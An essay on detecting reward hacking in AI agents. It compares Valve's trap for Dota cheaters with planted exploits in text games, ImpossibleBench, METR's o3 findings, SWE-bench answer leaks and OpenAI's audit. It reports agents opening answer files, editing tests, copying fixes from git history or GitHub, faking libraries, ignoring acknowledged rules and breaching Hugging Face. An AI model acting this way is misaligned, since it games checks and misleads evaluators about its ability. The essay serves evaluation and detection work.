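Game companies both plant traps that record cheating and review play afterwards. Evaluators can use either method to find out which exploits agents use when nobody has told them to attack.

### Valve's trap

In the online battle game Dota 2, players can't see everything their opponents are doing. But the game client, the program on each player's computer, holds some information it doesn't display, and some players ran software that read it.

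According to mxdwn Games (2023), the game's developer, Valve, announced on 21 February 2023 that it had permanently banned more than 40,000 accounts for using such software. PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap before banning them* quotes Valve's explanation. Once Valve understood the exploit, it released a patch that added a section of data to the client. The game never reads this data in normal play, but the cheating software could. Every account banned that day had read it, which gave Valve "extremely high confidence that every ban was well-deserved". HotHardware's *How Valve Set A Trap* adds that the software couldn't distinguish the planted data from real game data.

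A detector that flags suspiciously good play can mistake a skilled player for a cheater. If 40,000 of a game's 10 million players cheat, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest players would flag 99,600 of them, more than twice the number of cheaters. Valve's trap instead flags clients that read the planted data, regardless of how well the person plays. An honest player's client has no reason to read that data, so a false accusation would take something unusual, such as a bug in the client or another person using the account.

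The figures come from Valve and include only the cheats it caught, so they miss any software that worked in some other way. A trap like this works only while it stays secret, which is probably one reason Valve announced so many bans at once. Unlike a ban in Magic, which takes a card away from everyone, these bans affected only the accounts used to cheat.

### Exploits planted in text games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It gives the agent a simulated file system alongside each of 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and plants exploits in the files. Every action goes through a program that records an exploit as soon as the agent triggers it, so nobody needs a judging model to decide whether the agent cheated.

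In some single-player games, a file contains the answer, and opening it counts as a hack. Others have a bug that the agent can find by reading the source code. The altered Tower of Hanoi, for example, lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions, and anything the agent writes in another file appears in what the opponent reads each turn.

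Twelve models played five series of three games in each environment, and remembered the earlier games in a series. The hack rate here is the share of series in which a model used an exploit at least once:

| Model | Opens the answer | Uses the bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Edits what opponent reads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
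| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All twelve models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

A model's behaviour with one exploit does not reliably predict its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but used a planted bug in more than a quarter of its series, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely used the bugs but often read its opponent's instructions. Each figure for bugs comes from about 25 series and typically varies by nine or ten percentage points by chance, so small differences mean little.

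Roth and colleagues also tested five of the models under different conditions. Hack rates mostly rose as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Forbidding hacks reduced them but didn't stop them. Telling a model it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under this kind of pressure. When models played a series of ten Wordle games, they often took several games to find the exploit, but after using it once they nearly always used it again.

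The researchers also report the share of games a model wins when it doesn't hack, which averaged 52.1%. This may overstate honest ability, because if models hack when they are stuck, the games left in the count are mostly easier ones. Suppose an agent playing honestly would win 90% of 50 easy games and 20% of 50 hard ones, or 55% overall. If it hacks in half of the hard games, it wins 50 of the remaining 75, or 67%.

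Opening a planted file is also weaker evidence of cheating than reading Valve's planted data. An agent in an unfamiliar file system may open a file to see what it is, and the instructions for Wordle don't forbid this. Roth and colleagues say they can't always tell curiosity from cheating, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. But some models acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, which is some evidence of intent.

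Evaluators could reduce this doubt by planting a wrong answer in the file that nobody would reach honestly. An agent that submitted this answer must have used the file, and its score would not rise because the answer is wrong. Opening the file and ignoring it would do no harm.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini released in 2025, measures hacking without a planted file. As Roth and colleagues describe it, the benchmark takes existing programming problems and changes their tests to contradict the instructions. An agent can pass only by editing the tests or by writing code that satisfies them but violates the instructions, so the pass rate is also the hack rate. In τ-bench, by contrast, an agent can pass the impossible airline requests by doing nothing.

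Evaluators can treat every pass as a hack only if the agent knows that the instructions take precedence over the tests. Programmers often treat tests as the more precise statement of what a customer wants, and an agent that does the same may be making a reasonable choice. The hack rate may also be higher on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones, since an agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to cheat. Subtracting that rate from a model's score on another benchmark would therefore be a mistake.

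### What METR found in o3's runs

Traps miss exploits that evaluators haven't thought of. To find those, somebody has to examine the agents' actions, as ARC Prize's developers did when they watched replays of their games.

An early example is METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that a version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. The rate on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was more than 43 times as high; Zhong and colleagues give METR's figure as 30.4%. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led o3 to consider bypassing it. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different harness.

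METR's reviewers first looked for implausibly high scores on RE-Bench. Where they found cheating, they read every run on that group of tasks, which revealed many more cases because many attempts to cheat had failed. Looking for high scores didn't work for HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, so another model flagged suspicious runs and people checked them.

The reviewers compared the two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score check found three hacks and the reviewing model found four, including two that the score check also found. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have missed. Here the estimate is 3 × 4 / 2, or six hacks in total, of which the reviewers found five. The sample is tiny, and the estimate is too low if both methods miss the same subtle cheating. METR warns that it may have missed a significant amount.

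The cheating didn't seem to come from misunderstanding. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat had almost no effect. METR also paid people to do its tasks and rewarded high scores, but knows of only one case in which a person cheated in a similar way. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

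Rates for newer models vary widely, as Luo and colleagues' review of SWE-bench Pro runs showed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, when given an open network connection, contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%). In 25 of those runs, it downloaded the project it was supposed to be fixing. Comparing these figures with o3's doesn't show a trend, because METR counted attempts to cheat, while Dan and colleagues counted visits to websites.

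### SWE-bench and the answers in its history

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed. The agent receives the project as it was before the fix. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed.

Most projects use a program called Git to record every version of their code. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that returning a project to an earlier version doesn't delete the later ones. The official fix could therefore remain in the agent's workspace. In 2025, a report on SWE-bench's public issue page described how agents could find it there.

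Dan and colleagues note that the same leak later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to leaks through the project history or a web search. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that retrieved fixes from the history both in training and in SWE-bench Verified runs.

Removing the history doesn't solve the problem if an agent can go online. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a set of training tasks whose developers removed the history, but in 24 of 66 sessions the agent then fetched the project or its fix from the code-sharing site GitHub. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, hides the history until scoring begins and blocks network access except to approved sources of software packages.

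Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. The other 114 had inflated its score across the 731 tasks by about 16 percentage points.

If the evaluators had instead marked all 351 copied solutions as failures, the score would have fallen by 48 points. That drop would be a reasonable penalty for cheating, but the resulting score would be a poor estimate of the model's ability, because the model could solve most of those tasks without copying.

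### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and models trained on the answers. It doesn't mention the leak in the project history.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

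| Fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the instructions don't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it as if it covered the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, but o3 could usually solve those, so they are less likely to reject correct work.

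For the second problem, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task and test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks. In a separate run, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting from a later release of the software. The tests required that setting, but the instructions didn't include it.

Run review is much worse at catching a remembered answer than a copied one, because an agent that searches the project history leaves a record of its commands, while one that remembers the fix may just write it. GPT-5.2 did leave a sign, since it happened to mention the later release in its reasoning. Gui counts recall as honest work because the agent does nothing improper during the run, but the score can still overstate how well the model handles new bugs.

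OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks (34%) to be broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200.

Even when an agent passes a test honestly, its work may also fall short of what a project needs. METR (2026) paid software maintainers to review agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks and concluded that many passing patches would not be accepted into the projects.

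### Searching for answers that aren't there

Evaluators can also record attempts to cheat in an environment where cheating can't succeed. Gui gave twenty hard tasks from three large software projects, including Linux, to eight Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could read files but not change them. Gui had removed every later version from the project history and blocked the network.

Nearly every model still looked for the answer. Some searched the history for later versions, some went through Git's internal storage, and some searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They usually began honestly and started searching when they got stuck. None of the eight models looked for the answer on two of the easier tasks.

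Opus 4.8 was the exception, as its only flagged action was to check installed packages on a task about a faulty build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui didn't test any GPT models and chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, so the results don't show how often agents behave this way in everyday work.

Gui suggests that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked their answers. The reports from model developers make that plausible. In one training set mentioned in *Avalon-M1*, 11 of the 19 runs that earned full marks had fetched something from the network. But Gui didn't test the idea directly by training a model with and without such leaks.

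Searching for an existing fix isn't always cheating. An engineer who finds a bug in Linux would be sensible to check whether a newer version has already fixed it. Evaluators who want to count such a search as a violation should tell the agent to work out the fix itself.

Some agents in Gui's study also tested the limits of the isolated environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. An exploit can therefore harm people outside the test. Playtesting has no close parallel to this risk, since EA's hockey agents could do nothing worse than score unfair goals.

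### Objections to planted exploits

A trap may tempt a model that would not otherwise have cheated. Valve's trap didn't have this problem, because only people already running cheating software could see the planted data. But an agent may come across an answer file while exploring for legitimate reasons. Roth and colleagues found that models hacked less when the exploit was harder to find, so a hack rate depends partly on where the evaluators put the file.

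The trap can also change the rest of the run, because models often repeated an exploit after first using it. Evaluators should measure ability in runs without traps and measure cheating in separate runs. They can also place the trap where an agent can find it only by breaking a clearly stated rule.

Capable models may recognise a trap, and a model that avoided one for that reason would look the same as an honest model unless its reasoning showed why. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer, which might mean that it was honest or that the file looked like bait. Even if it didn't recognise the trap, no hacks in roughly 60 series is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Recognising a test also doesn't always stop a model from cheating. In one of Gui's runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and used this as a clue to where the answer might be.

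This problem is likely to grow for traps that become public, since later models may see them in training. Evaluators can keep some traps private and replace them regularly. METR warns that punishing a model in training for detected hacks may teach it to cheat in ways the detector misses, and suggests repairing the scoring function instead.

The objection that planted exploits may not resemble natural ones is harder to answer. If a model's hack rate changes so much from one planted exploit to another, there is little reason to expect that rate to predict what the model does with an exploit nobody planted. Dan and colleagues found that when agents couldn't download a software library, some built a fake one outside the patch they would submit. These runs passed in the agent's workspace but failed when the evaluators tested the patch in a clean copy. An evaluator would probably not have thought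 to plant that opportunity.

Traps can still help with natural exploits by testing the people or models that review runs. Suppose a trap records 50 hacks and a reviewer who doesn't know about the trap spots 40 of them, or about 80% of hacks of that kind. If the same reviewer finds 24 confirmed hacks in ordinary runs, the true number may be about 30. It could be much higher if natural exploits are subtler than the planted ones, so evaluators should use several kinds of trap and report the reviewer's detection rate for each.
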